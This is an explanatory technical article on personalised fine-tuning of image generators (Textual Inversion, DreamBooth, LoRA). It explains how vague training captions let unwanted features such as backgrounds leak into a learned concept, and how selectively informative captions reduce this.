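# The specification gap in personalised fine-tuning of image generators

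## How an image generator is fine-tuned on a user's own pictures

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written prompt. Personalised fine-tuning trains such a generator further on a few pictures from one user, so that it can draw something that words alone do not fully specify, such as a particular dog, a fabric or an illustrator's way of drawing. The generator before this training is called the base model, and the user's pictures are called the reference images. The practice took its present shape in August 2022, when two research groups published methods for it.

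A longer prompt does not replace fine-tuning on the user's pictures. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) showed paid annotators four pictures of an object and asked them to describe it, in at most 12 or at most 30 words, well enough for an artist to recreate it. Images generated from these captions kept the object's most prominent features but lost finer ones, such as the colour pattern on a teapot.

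Suppose a user has four photographs of her dog, a brown terrier with one white ear, lying on a green sofa. She wants pictures of the dog in other places and poses. Whichever training method she picks will reuse the procedure that produced the base model.

### Noise, prediction and text

Most generators that people personalise are diffusion models. Training one means adding noise to captioned images and having a network predict the noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced the computation required by training in a compressed space. An encoder converts each image to a smaller grid of numbers, the latent $z$, and a decoder turns a latent back into an image.

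A single training step starts from one latent. The program draws a random time $t$ between 0 and 1 and a grid of random noise $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution, then mixes the two:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ follow a fixed schedule, so that $z_t$ is nearly clean when $t$ is close to 0 and nearly pure noise when $t$ is close to 1. The network receives $z_t$, the time and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The denoising loss measures how far off that estimate is:

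$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $y$ is the caption, and $\tau$ is a text encoder that turns it into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The denoising network is $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$. The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ means the sum of squared differences over the whole grid, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over captioned images, noise draws and times. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce $L$. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes the predicted noise over many steps and decodes what remains.

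The text enters through cross-attention, a set of layers inside the denoising network:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \qquad K = W_K\,\tau(y), \qquad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

The network's intermediate features $\varphi(z_t)$ hold one vector for each position in the picture. Three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, turn these features into queries $Q$ and the token vectors into keys $K$ and values $V$; $d$ is the length of a key. At each position, the layer compares the query with every token's key, and the softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The layer then uses these weights to average the values for that position. For example, the token "beach" can have a large weight where sand is forming and a small one elsewhere. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Undisclosed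 Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* that the queries change as the picture takes shape, while the keys and values come directly from the text. Adding a new word, or giving an existing word a new meaning, is therefore enough to alter the image.

The parts of image generators have changed since 2021. Rombach's group used a convolutional network as the denoiser and a small language model, BERT, as the text encoder. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, 2026) describes Krea 2, an open base model that combines a transformer denoiser with text features from Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model. Some newer generators also use flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise towards the image instead of the noise itself. Fine-tuning still consists of adding noise to the user's photographs and training the network to restore them, given a caption.

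### Three ways to add a concept

Textual Inversion, by Gal and colleagues, freezes the whole generator and adds one made-up word, $S_*$, to its vocabulary. Training adjusts only the vector $v$ behind that word, so it minimises the loss above over $v$ alone: $v_* = \arg\min_v L(v)$. The captions come from neutral templates such as "A photo of $S_*$". The vector starts as a copy of an ordinary word's vector, such as "cat" for a cat, and is trained for 5,000 steps on three to five pictures. Afterwards, $S_*$ can be used in any prompt like a normal word. Because the generator is frozen, no vector can make it draw the terrier's markings if it cannot already do so.

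In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) retrained the generator itself. Fine-tuning pairs each reference image with a training caption, and they gave every picture of a subject the same one, "a [identifier] [class noun]". For the terrier, that is "a [v] dog" or, in the variant common today, "a photo of [v] dog". They chose this formula to avoid "the overhead of writing detailed image descriptions".

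The identifier, or trigger token, is the word the learned content should attach to. Ordinary words such as "special" work poorly because training must first undo their old meaning. Random strings such as "xxy5syt00" are little better, since the tokenizer may split them into single letters that have strong associations. Ruiz and colleagues therefore searched the tokenizer's vocabulary for short, rare tokens. The class noun, "dog", ties the new token to what the base model already encodes about dogs, including how they look from behind, which the four photographs may not show. About 1,000 training steps on three to five pictures were enough, which took roughly five minutes on one A100 data-centre GPU. Training also used an additional loss term, prior preservation, to keep the plain word "dog" from drifting towards this one animal.

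Retraining every weight leaves the user with a full copy of the model for each subject. Hu and his co-workers at Microsoft had already met that problem with language models. Their remedy, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) presented in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction in the form of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than either $d$ or $k$. A 3,072 by 3,072 matrix has about 9.4 million entries; at rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together have 98,304, or about 1 per cent as many. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the base model. For the language model GPT-3, using rank 4 and correcting only some of the matrices reduced the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user can add $BA$ to the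 weights, which does not slow generation, and subtract it again to load a different correction.

LoRA determines which numbers training can change and leaves the content of the captions open, so it combines easily with the DreamBooth recipe. *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) describes that combination as the popular choice in practice.

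### Scoring the result

A generator fine-tuned on pictures of a user's dog can fail by drawing a different dog or by ignoring the rest of the prompt. Subject fidelity measures how closely the generated images reproduce what the user wanted learned, and text alignment measures how well they follow everything else in the prompt. The three standard scores are all cosine similarities between embeddings, the vectors a network uses to summarise an image or a text. CLIP-T is the average similarity between the prompt and the generated image according to CLIP, a model that places texts and images in one shared space. CLIP-I is the average similarity between generated and real images of the subject, also according to CLIP. DINO makes the same image-to-image comparison with a vision network trained without labels, so its training did not encourage it to discard the differences between individual dogs.

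Ruiz and colleagues preferred DINO to CLIP-I for that reason. They tested 30 subjects with 25 prompts each and four images per prompt, 3,000 images in all, on Google's generator Imagen and on Stable Diffusion, an open latent diffusion model:

| Method | DINO | CLIP-I | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of the subject | 0.774 | 0.885 | – |
| DreamBooth on Imagen | 0.696 | 0.812 | 0.306 |
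| DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion | 0.668 | 0.803 | 0.305 |
| Textual Inversion on Stable Diffusion | 0.569 | 0.780 | 0.255 |

The first row is a practical ceiling, because even two real photographs of the same dog differ. People noticed the gaps between the methods, even though they look small. When 72 participants compared the two methods on Stable Diffusion, they preferred DreamBooth for subject fidelity in 68 per cent of cases and the other method in 22 per cent. For following the prompt, they preferred DreamBooth in 81 per cent of cases and the other method in 12 per cent.

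In a smaller test on five subjects, the researchers changed the class noun in the captions but kept the same pictures. The DINO score was 0.744 with the right noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. When they captioned backpacks as a "can", the generated backpacks were sometimes cylindrical. Both image scores compare whole pictures, including the background.

### What people personalise with now

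Few users in late 2026 would start from the generators of 2022. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) introduces an open model with 5.6 billion parameters, including a checkpoint meant for fine-tuning. The training packages Diffusers and AI Toolkit supported LoRA fine-tuning of this checkpoint from the day of its release. The company compares the model with two other open models, Qwen-Image 2.1 (7 billion parameters) and Krea 2 (12.9 billion).

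LoRA is the usual method. *Not All Layers Are Created Equal* (2026) attributes its spread to its small files, which users can store separately for each subject and share through public repositories. Qiu and colleagues cite a study of 221,304 model assets on a single site, CivitAI. A list of creative tools in *Dream machine* (2026) includes LoRA trainers for Qwen-Image and Z-Image, along with ready-made LoRAs for relighting, pose transfer and object removal, so the technique is now used for much more than pets and portraits. Textual Inversion is now mainly a research topic. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) develops it further and gives its main attraction as needing far less computation than DreamBooth.

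The main alternative, the encoder method, skips the user's training run. Developers train a network once on many subjects, and it then converts a reference image into features that are fed to the generator alongside the prompt. *Training for Identity, Inference for Controllability* (2025) reports that tuning on each subject gives high fidelity but takes a lot of computation. It adds that early encoders still needed a short round of tuning to refine a coarse first guess, while recent ones need none. Gal and colleagues had considered encoders in 2022 but decided against them because they thought an encoder would probably need web-scale training to offer the same freedom.

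General-purpose editing models have since made reference images an ordinary input. FLUX 3 Image Klein accepts up to ten at generation time, and so does Qwen-Image 2.1, according to *Qwen-Image-2.1*, Unsloth's guide to running that model locally. The user would attach the four photographs of the terrier to the prompt and wait a few seconds.

Reference images may be good enough for a dog with few distinctive features, but a user would still fine-tune to get details such as a white ear on the correct side of the head. *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026) finds that two reference-image methods on an earlier FLUX model, EasyControl and OminiControl, often lose the details that distinguish one member of a class from another, and concludes that faithful results still need tuning on the subject. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but Black Forest Labs' *Introducing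 FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), which advertises the reference fidelity of the company's latest model, also offers to license weights to firms that want to fine-tune on their own products or visual style.

### From four photographs to a first picture

The terrier's owner picks FLUX 3 Image Klein and a LoRA trainer. She uploads her four photographs and accepts the trigger token that the program suggests. The only text she writes is the class noun, "dog". The program pairs each photograph with the same caption, "a photo of [v] dog", and encodes the photographs as latents.

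At each training step, the program picks one photograph, draws a time and some noise, mixes the noise into the photograph, and has the network make its prediction under the caption. It then computes the squared error over the whole picture and adjusts $A$ and $B$ slightly to reduce it. At one photograph per step, 1,000 steps use each of the four about 250 times. Lee and colleagues (2024) note that a model that underfits does not reproduce the subject consistently, while one that overfits has trouble putting it into new settings, and that users often rely on stopping early to strike a balance. Ruiz and colleagues also saw overfitting in plain fine-tuning, which could reproduce the surroundings in the reference images along with the subject. Outputs resembled the training pictures most when the prompt suggested a similar setting.

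The owner loads the finished file and types "a photo of [v] dog asleep in the sun". The first image plainly shows her terrier, brown with the white ear on the correct side. Its eyes are shut and sunlight falls across its back, though none of her four photographs show that pose or light. The dog is lying on her green sofa, which was in every picture she uploaded but isn't mentioned in the prompt or any training caption.

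## Why a short description does not settle what is learned

The green sofa appeared in the owner's first picture because a model that draws the sofa has a lower loss on her four photographs than one that leaves it out. Nothing she supplied marks the sofa as unwanted. *Diffu-LoRA* (2026), a variant of DreamBooth with LoRA, describes the usual aim of personalised fine-tuning as keeping the visual characteristics that the reference images share and avoiding incidental properties such as a particular background, viewpoint or pose. Yet it pairs every image with the usual DreamBooth caption. A sofa that appears in all four photographs is both shared and incidental, and such a caption does not indicate whether the model should keep it.

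### The lowest loss reproduces the photographs

For a finite set of training images, the minimum of the denoising loss has an exact formula. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) describes it: the best estimate of the clean image is an average of the training images, each weighted by how likely it is to have produced the noisy input. If all four photographs have the same caption and the network is flexible enough, the best estimate $\hat z$ and the matching noise prediction $\epsilon^*$ are

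$$\hat z(z_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i z_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert z_t - \alpha_t z_i\rVert_2^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\exp\left(-\lVert z_t - \alpha_t z_j\rVert_2^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\right)}$$

$$\epsilon^*(z_t, t) = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t\, \hat z(z_t)}{\sigma_t}$$

where $z_1$ to $z_4$ are the latents of the photographs. When the input is almost pure noise, the four weights are nearly equal. As the noise falls, the closest photograph takes almost all the weight, and generation ends at one of the four. A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly would therefore generate only its training data, as *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) points out. Classifiers can fit every training example and still do well on new ones. For diffusion models, according to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), reaching the minimum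 is harmful in itself.

The formula does not single out the dog. If the terrier fills a quarter of each picture, three quarters of the terms in the squared error come from the sofa and the room. Prior preservation does not change this. In *Diffu-LoRA*, the frozen base model first generates images from a prompt such as "a dog", and training then includes those images under that prompt. [v] still has to represent everything that distinguishes the four photographs from these images of ordinary dogs, including the sofa.

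### A new prompt lies outside the training data

Suppose the owner now types "a photo of [v] dog on a beach". No training caption mentioned a beach, so the loss never measured the network's predictions under this prompt. Two sets of weights could have the same loss on the four photographs, but one might draw the terrier on bare sand while the other adds the sofa. Which set of weights training produces depends on the base model and on details such as starting values and the number of steps.

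D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define the general problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. One of their examples is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average duration of infection $D$. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so the case counts determine only that difference. Two pairs of values can fit the early counts identically but predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart, and the starting value of $D$ determines which pair the procedure returns. With real genetic data, the researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that performed alike on British participants. Their performance on other participants varied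 far more, and the rank correlation between scores on the two groups was only 0.135.

D'Amour and colleagues' definition of underspecification assumes labelled examples and a held-out test. The terrier's owner has no useful held-out test, because any photograph she kept back would also show the sofa, and a model that had stored the sofa would pass. They also distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the best predictor for the training data has to use a misleading feature. The lowest-loss model draws the sofa when given the training caption, which is a structural failure. Its response to the beach prompt is underspecified, because the photographs provide no basis for choosing one output over another.

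In practice, the base model's prior tendencies settle what the data leave open. In *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) note that any description of reasonable length omits most of a scene's visual detail, such as the light source, the texture of a carpet or the camera angle. They expect a model to "revert to correlations in its training data" for whatever the prompt leaves open. Their position paper reports no measurements and concerns prompts to general-purpose generators. But the argument about omission does not depend on the number of images, so it applies equally to a training caption such as "a photo of [v] dog". Fine-tuning adds a second set of correlations. In the pretraining data, dogs appear on beaches, lawns and sofas, while in the owner's photographs [v] appears only on one sofa.

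Leaving a detail out of training captions can change what a model draws from later prompts. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, then prompted them for a blue triangle. With complete captions, the models drew it correctly. As the word "red" was masked in more of the red-triangle captions, the output moved from blue through purple to red, even though the test prompt still specified blue, because the models had come to associate "triangle" with red. With half the captions masked, three of five runs failed under the normal prompt, but exaggerating the colour value in the prompt produced blue triangles in all five, so even the models that had failed were able to draw the right image.

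Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, used shapes with three two-valued properties: shape, colour and size. They trained a diffusion transformer on four of the eight combinations and used classifiers to check whether its images had all the requested properties:

| Conditioning during training | Seen combinations | New, one property changed | New, two properties changed |
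|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values of all properties | 97.3% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Text descriptions | 74.2% | 71.4% | 48.4% |
| Text descriptions with some properties omitted | 76.6% | 62.5% | 1.6% |

Using text lowered accuracy even on combinations the model had seen, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows. Omitting properties did not reduce accuracy on seen combinations but removed almost all of it on the hardest new one. In a related test with randomly omitted properties, the model tended to fall back on a similar training example, drawing a big red triangle when the prompt specified a big blue one. An image generator makes the same kind of error when it is asked for a terrier on a beach and includes the sofa from the training photos. But both studies used small models trained from scratch. A modern base model has already been trained on images of many dogs in many places, so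 the beach prompt is much more likely to work.

### Seven readings of one token

Suppose the owner photographs the terrier again in four different places, so that the sofa is gone. This time the dog is sitting and wearing a red collar in every picture. Identity, collar and pose are now common to all four. If [v] stands for some set of features $F$, and $A_i$ is the set of features visible in photograph $i$, then $F$ fits the evidence when every photograph contains all of it:

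$$F \neq \varnothing, \qquad F \subseteq A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n$$

If every photograph shares the same $k$ features, $2^k - 1$ non-empty sets of those features fit the photographs, so three features give seven sets. The table shows what happens when the owner adds a fifth photograph of the terrier without its collar, either sitting or standing.

| Possible meaning of [v] | Original four | Plus one sitting, no collar | Plus one standing, no collar |
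|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | fits | fits | fits |
| Collar | fits | – | – |
| Pose | fits | fits | – |
| Identity and collar | fits | – | – |
| Identity and pose | fits | fits | – |
| Collar and pose | fits | – | – |
| Identity, collar and pose | fits | – | – |
| **Number that fit** | **7** | **3** | **1** |

The added picture is a counterexample image, meaning that it has the target feature but lacks an unwanted feature that the others share. One well-chosen picture can rule out several unwanted features at once, while more pictures like the original four would rule out none.

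The count also depends on which features one thinks to list. Ten shared features would give 1,023 sets, and four photographs from one phone may well share the lens, camera height, season and the dog's haircut. The dog's identity also combines several features, including its brown coat, white ear and build.

### Where training departs from the set logic

In the table, a feature either belongs to the token or does not, but the loss contains no such rule. Storing a feature lowers the loss if it helps to reproduce even one photograph. If the five photographs share a single caption, and four show the collar and one does not, the lowest-loss model generates each of the five equally often, so it draws the collar in four pictures out of five. With the counterexample included, a model that always draws the collar no longer has the lowest loss, but the collar has only become less frequent.

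Training usually stops well short of that minimum. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) reports that, in tests with 128 to 32,768 small greyscale images of faces, copying began later with larger training sets. With the largest set, the losses on training faces and unseen faces were still close after 11 million steps. Four photographs are far fewer than the smallest set tested, which suggests that copying can begin early.

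*From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) examines the extreme case of training on a single image. Stable Diffusion 2.1 passes through an abstraction phase before it learns to reproduce the image exactly. This phase also appears with a rank-1 LoRA that does not change the text cross-attention weights. Another experiment stored the image in eight added vectors. When the length of each vector was held at 8, the model did not reproduce the image exactly within 10,000 steps; at 17, it did so by step 1,000. The transition therefore depends on both training time and how strongly the added vectors can act on the model.

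Stopping training before the model copies its examples does not determine which features it has learned by then. Park and colleagues found that models learn a property sooner when changing it alters the pixels more, as when they increased the contrast between red and blue or the size difference between large and small shapes. If the same holds in fine-tuning, the model would learn a large green sofa before a white ear. Their images were only 32 by 32 pixels and their models had no pretraining, but *HiFi Tuner* (2023) reports a related problem with real photographs. In Textual Inversion, backgrounds strongly influence the learned vector and use up capacity that the subject needs.

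### Ruling a feature out and explaining it away

The owner can try to separate the collar from [v] by adding a photograph of the dog without it, or by changing the caption to "a photo of [v] dog wearing a red collar". Meanings that include the collar don't fit the new photograph. All seven meanings still fit under the longer caption, because the collar still appears wherever [v] does. The model can now store the collar in [v], in the words "red collar" or partly in both, and the loss can be equally low in each case.

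The caption helps because training starts from a base model. If "red collar" already makes that model draw a red collar, the collar adds little to the training error from the first step, leaving little for the trigger token [v] to learn. The caption does not help where the base model cannot draw what the words name. "Red collar" only partly describes a woven collar with an engraved tag, so the weave and the tag still contribute error, and [v] can learn them.

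This remedy is less suited to some kinds of feature because captions rarely mention them. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, counted mentions of 146 visual concepts in LAION-400M, a large collection of images and captions from the web. The average colour concept appeared in 2.16 per cent of captions and the average post-processing concept in 0.0118 per cent. Two CLIP-type models trained on the collection recognised animals and objects better than emotions or character traits. Some of that gap may exist because emotions and traits are harder to see, but an owner can still expect the base model to help less in explaining away a photo filter than a collar.

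Detailed captions do not remove the problem at the minimum of the loss either. A flexible network can make a different prediction for each caption, so the best estimate is computed separately for each one. With four photographs and four different captions, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces each photograph from its own caption. The plain prompt "a photo of [v] dog" appears in none of the training pairs, so minimising the loss does not determine what the model generates for it. Explaining away therefore depends on the base model's ability to recombine words, and on stopping training before it destroys that ability.

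The two remedies also work together. Suppose the owner writes "red collar" in the captions of the four original photographs and leaves it out of the caption for the collarless one. The dog appears in every photograph, but the collar appears only in those whose captions mention it. The photographs themselves therefore support associating the collar with the words "red collar" rather than with the dog.

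Someone still has to choose what the captions name. Qiu and colleagues instruct a captioner, a vision-language model that writes captions, to describe only visible factors that vary across images, such as pose, clothing, scene and lighting. Whatever stays constant is left for the trigger token to represent. That suits a set in which only the identity is constant. Applied literally to the owner's first four photographs, the rule would leave out the sofa, which she needs to name. Caption experiments have examined such cases. In *Selectively Informative Description can Reduce Undesired Embedding Entanglements in Text-to-Image Personalization* (2024), a purse reappeared in new pictures along with the object next to it.

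A made-up word can also serve as the second place. *Towards More Accurate Personalized Image Generation* (2025) adds one such token per image to store everything except the subject. The base model initially attaches no meaning to a new token, so the method uses a mask and an extra loss term to control what each token stores.

### Why similar and nested concepts are hardest

An owner who doesn't want the model to learn a dog's collar as part of the dog can photograph the dog without it, or write "collar" in the captions, since the base model already knows that word. With nested concepts, one or both of these options disappear. No photograph can show an individual terrier without also showing a terrier. Writing "terrier" in the captions can help separate the breed from the individual, but the word also covers part of what makes this dog recognisable. The model may then associate some of the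 dog's features with "terrier" and omit them when a prompt leaves that word out. A breeder who wants to teach the breed has an easier task, because photographs of other terriers can show that this dog's white ear is not part of the breed.

A style is likewise hard to separate from its usual subjects. If an illustrator has only drawn foxes, no existing drawing shows the style without a fox, and only the illustrator could make one. The word "fox" accounts for a generic fox. What remains includes the quality of the line and the way this illustrator shapes a muzzle, and the drawings do not show whether that muzzle shape belongs to the style or to the animal.

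Varied examples help less when a feature cannot appear on its own. Closed eyes always come with a face, and *Lego* (2023) reports that Textual Inversion could not learn "closed eyes" from several different subjects without their appearance leaking into the new word. *DDB* (2025), a method that generates pictures to balance biased datasets, had a similar problem with hair colour. A token trained on pictures of non-blond women generated a non-blond woman where the method needed only the hair.

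### What the identifiability results require

A feature is identifiable if all models that fit the data equally well represent it in the same way, apart from how they label or scale it. Recent theorems on image-text training give conditions for this, and four photographs that share one caption violate most of them.

Cai and colleagues study contrastive training, in which an image encoder and a text encoder learn to give matching images and captions similar vectors, as in CLIP. They prove that if captions omit some properties and misstate others, the best encoders depend only on the properties that the captions state reliably. More data of the same kind does not change this result. In simulations with ten independent properties, the learned vectors predicted the properties named in the captions almost perfectly and the omitted ones hardly at all. When the properties were correlated, some omitted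 ones became partly predictable from the named ones.

The proof uses a simplified version of the contrastive loss and assumes unlimited data, properties that vary continuously, and a positive probability for every combination of them. But the owner's first set has no picture of the terrier without a sofa. The proof also concerns an encoder, which can discard a property that captions never mention, whereas a generator has to draw something in its place. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect an unnamed sofa to be left out of [v].

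*SmartCLIP* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest formal parallel to the feature-set example. Suppose one caption of a teddy-bear picture names the bear and a pen, and another names the bear and a chair. The training objective matches each caption to the smallest part of the image's vector that fits it. Under the paper's conditions, the overlap is identifiable, so the encoder can isolate "bear" even if no caption names the bear alone. The same holds for any intersection or union of what the captions name. The theorem requires smooth, reversible links between features and data, and every kind of image content must be able to occur with every selection of named concepts. A single unchanging caption gives only one selection, and its intersection with itself is everything it covers, so the method would not separate anything within "[v] dog" even if the other conditions held.

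*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is more closely related to image generators. It presents a theorem about concepts built from smaller visual details. Kong, Xie and colleagues argue that if a knight and a horse always appear together, a model learns one fused concept until other data breaks the correlation. One condition of the theorem, variability, is that a concept governing $n$ details must take at least $n + 1$ values with sufficiently different effects on them. Even a single detail would therefore require two values, but the trigger token takes only one across all four photographs. Another condition, sparsity, is that for each detail there must be a group of concepts that have only that detail in common. This condition also fails in the second set of photographs, because the white ear and the red collar both belong to "[v] dog" and to no other concept.

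The theorem also assumes that the competing models match the whole distribution of images. Kong and colleagues tested its implications on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1 Schnell, whose pretraining data are far more varied than any user's set. Such data include many dogs with collars and many without, so a base model can treat the collar as separate from the dog before the owner uploads anything. The engraved tag appears only in her photographs, so she would have to provide images both with and without it.

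## Captions that name what should not be learned

An owner who cannot photograph her dog away from its sofa can still rewrite the captions. The captions that have worked best in experiments describe in detail whatever the model should not learn and include almost nothing about what it should. For the terrier, "a photo of [v] dog lying on a green velvet sofa" is a better caption than "a photo of [v] dog, brown with one white ear". The first describes the sofa in ordinary words, which leaves [v] to represent the coat and the ear, whereas the second leaves [v] to represent the sofa.

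Kim, Park and Rhee tested this rule in detail in *Selectively Informative Description can Reduce Undesired Embedding Entanglements in Text-to-Image Personalization*. They call a caption that follows the rule a selectively informative description, or SID.

### Five kinds of unwanted feature

Kim, Park and Rhee drew on earlier papers and their own experiments to identify five "biases", features of the reference images that commonly leak into the trigger token. Background bias is the sofa problem, in which the setting of the photographs reappears in new pictures. In nearby-object bias, the unwanted feature is a separate object beside the subject, such as a purse next to a perfume bottle. In tied-object bias, the unwanted object is attached to the subject or fills it. For example, a bowl photographed with blueberries still contains them when the prompt specifies lemons.

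Substance bias arises only when the user wants the model to learn a style. Every object in the reference images is then unwanted, and a model trained on pictures of sunflowers may add sunflowers to other scenes. Pose bias is most likely with a single reference image, though several pictures in similar poses can also cause it.

A user could crop out the purse or mask the sofa, but cannot crop or mask out a sitting posture, because it has no outline of its own. The user can, however, name the posture in a caption as easily as the sofa.

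### Scoring the dog and the sofa separately

The usual image-similarity scores are a poor test of captions because a copied background raises them. Kim, Park and Rhee give an example with the prompt "A [v] dog in a chef outfit", in which a generated image of the wrong dog in front of the landscape from the reference picture scored higher than one of the right dog in a new setting.

They therefore used Grounded-SAM, a program that outlines whatever object a word names, to split each reference image into the subject and everything else. Let $r_1,\dots,r_N$ be the reference images and $g_1,\dots,g_M$ the images generated from one prompt. The mask $s(r_n)$ is 1 on the subject's pixels and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies an image by a mask pixel by pixel, and $f$ is CLIP's image encoder with its output scaled to length 1. Subject-alignment (SA) and non-subject-disentanglement (NSD) are then

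$$\mathrm{SA} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f\big(r_n \odot s(r_n)\big)^{\top} f(g_m)$$

$$\mathrm{NSD} = 1 - \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f\big(r_n \odot (1 - s(r_n))\big)^{\top} f(g_m)$$

SA is high when the generated images resemble the cut-out dog, and NSD is high when they do not resemble the sofa and the room. The researchers measured text alignment with the ordinary CLIP score after deleting [v] from the prompt.

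Neither new measure separates the dog from the rest of the generated image. A model that drew something unrelated would have a high NSD, so NSD and SA only make sense together. Pose is part of the subject's pixels, so a copied pose can raise SA. The measures also cannot assess style, because no mask separates a style from the picture. Kim, Park and Rhee left style out of all their numerical tests.

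### Four caption designs

Kim, Park and Rhee compared four ways of writing a training caption. Their main tests used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 15 subjects, with 25 prompts per subject and 20 images per prompt, for a total of 7,500 images. The table shows the scores they report, with captions for the terrier to illustrate each design.

| What the caption contains | Example for the terrier | Text alignment | SA | NSD |
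|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject named | a [v] dog | 0.290 | 0.686 | 0.299 |
| Subject and unwanted objects named | a [v] dog on a sofa | 0.311 | 0.685 | 0.342 |
| Subject named, unwanted objects described (SID) | a [v] dog on a green velvet sofa with a fringed blanket | 0.317 | 0.686 | 0.352 |
| Subject and unwanted objects described | a brown [v] dog with one white ear on a green velvet sofa with a fringed blanket | 0.325 | 0.659 | 0.348 |

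Most of the benefit comes from mentioning the sofa at all. Naming the unwanted objects raised NSD by 0.043, and describing them added another 0.010. Text alignment followed a similar pattern, rising by 0.021 and then 0.006. The table has no error margins, so the smaller gains could partly be noise.

Attention maps suggest that the extra detail helps in hard cases. In the perfume bottle example, the trigger token [v] had large cross-attention weights over the purse both when the caption omitted the purse and when it only named it. When the caption described the purse, the weights were mostly over the bottle. The word "purse" accounts only for a generic purse, which leaves this one's colour and hardware for [v] to learn.

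Describing the subject as well lowered SA from 0.686 to 0.659, and the example images show a clear loss of identity. If every caption mentions the dog's white ear, the model can associate part of the ear's exact shape and position with the words "one white ear", and a later prompt without those words may produce a dog without it. This happened by accident in one of the tests, when a caption described the label on a jar and the fine-tuned model drew the jar without the label.

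The class noun is an exception to the advice to leave the subject undescribed. In the DreamBooth experiments, removing it cut subject fidelity by more than half. This effect may depend on the type of generator. *Personalized Text-to-Image Generation with Auto-Regressive Models* (2025) tested a model that builds an image token by token instead of removing noise. After all its transformer layers were fine-tuned, captions with the class noun gave only slightly better results than captions without it.

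### Instructing the captioner

Writing such captions by hand is slow, so Kim, Park and Rhee used a captioner. They told it which object was the subject, instructed it to describe the rest of the picture in detail, and then inserted [v] into the resulting sentence. For style images, they began the instruction with "Describe the image in one sentence in detail", specified the caption's opening words, and told the captioner not to describe the style.

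Captioners are normally built to describe the main subject, so this instruction conflicts with their usual task. LLaVA, an open model, tended to describe the subject too much or the other objects too little. BLIP-2, an older one, could not follow the full instruction and wrote simple captions. GPT-4 followed it best and reached an NSD of 0.354, against 0.340 for LLaVA and 0.343 for BLIP-2. All three beat the plain template's 0.299, and BLIP-2's short captions did about as well as just naming the unwanted objects. These were 2023 captioners, and the researchers expected newer ones to change the ranking.

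### What viewers noticed

In a human study, 130 participants compared images from DreamBooth with and without SID. Each participant answered four questions about each of 10 subjects, for a total of 5,200 responses. For every question, they saw one image from each method in random order and could answer that they were undecided.

| Question | DreamBooth | DreamBooth with SID | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
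| Subject-alignment | 36.2% | 40.6% | 23.2% |
| Non-subject-disentanglement | 10.9% | 68.8% | 20.3% |
| Text alignment | 7.8% | 59.7% | 32.5% |
| Overall | 15.5% | 70.9% | 13.6% |

Participants seem to have preferred SID overall because of how it handled the subject's surroundings and because its images followed the prompt more closely. The two methods were only 4.4 percentage points apart on likeness to the subject, which fits their nearly identical SA scores. Most participants came from the researchers' university, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one for unwanted objects.

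Better captions also make a subject easier to edit. When a prompt specified a new colour for the dog, ordinary DreamBooth recoloured the sofa, while the model trained with SID recoloured the dog.

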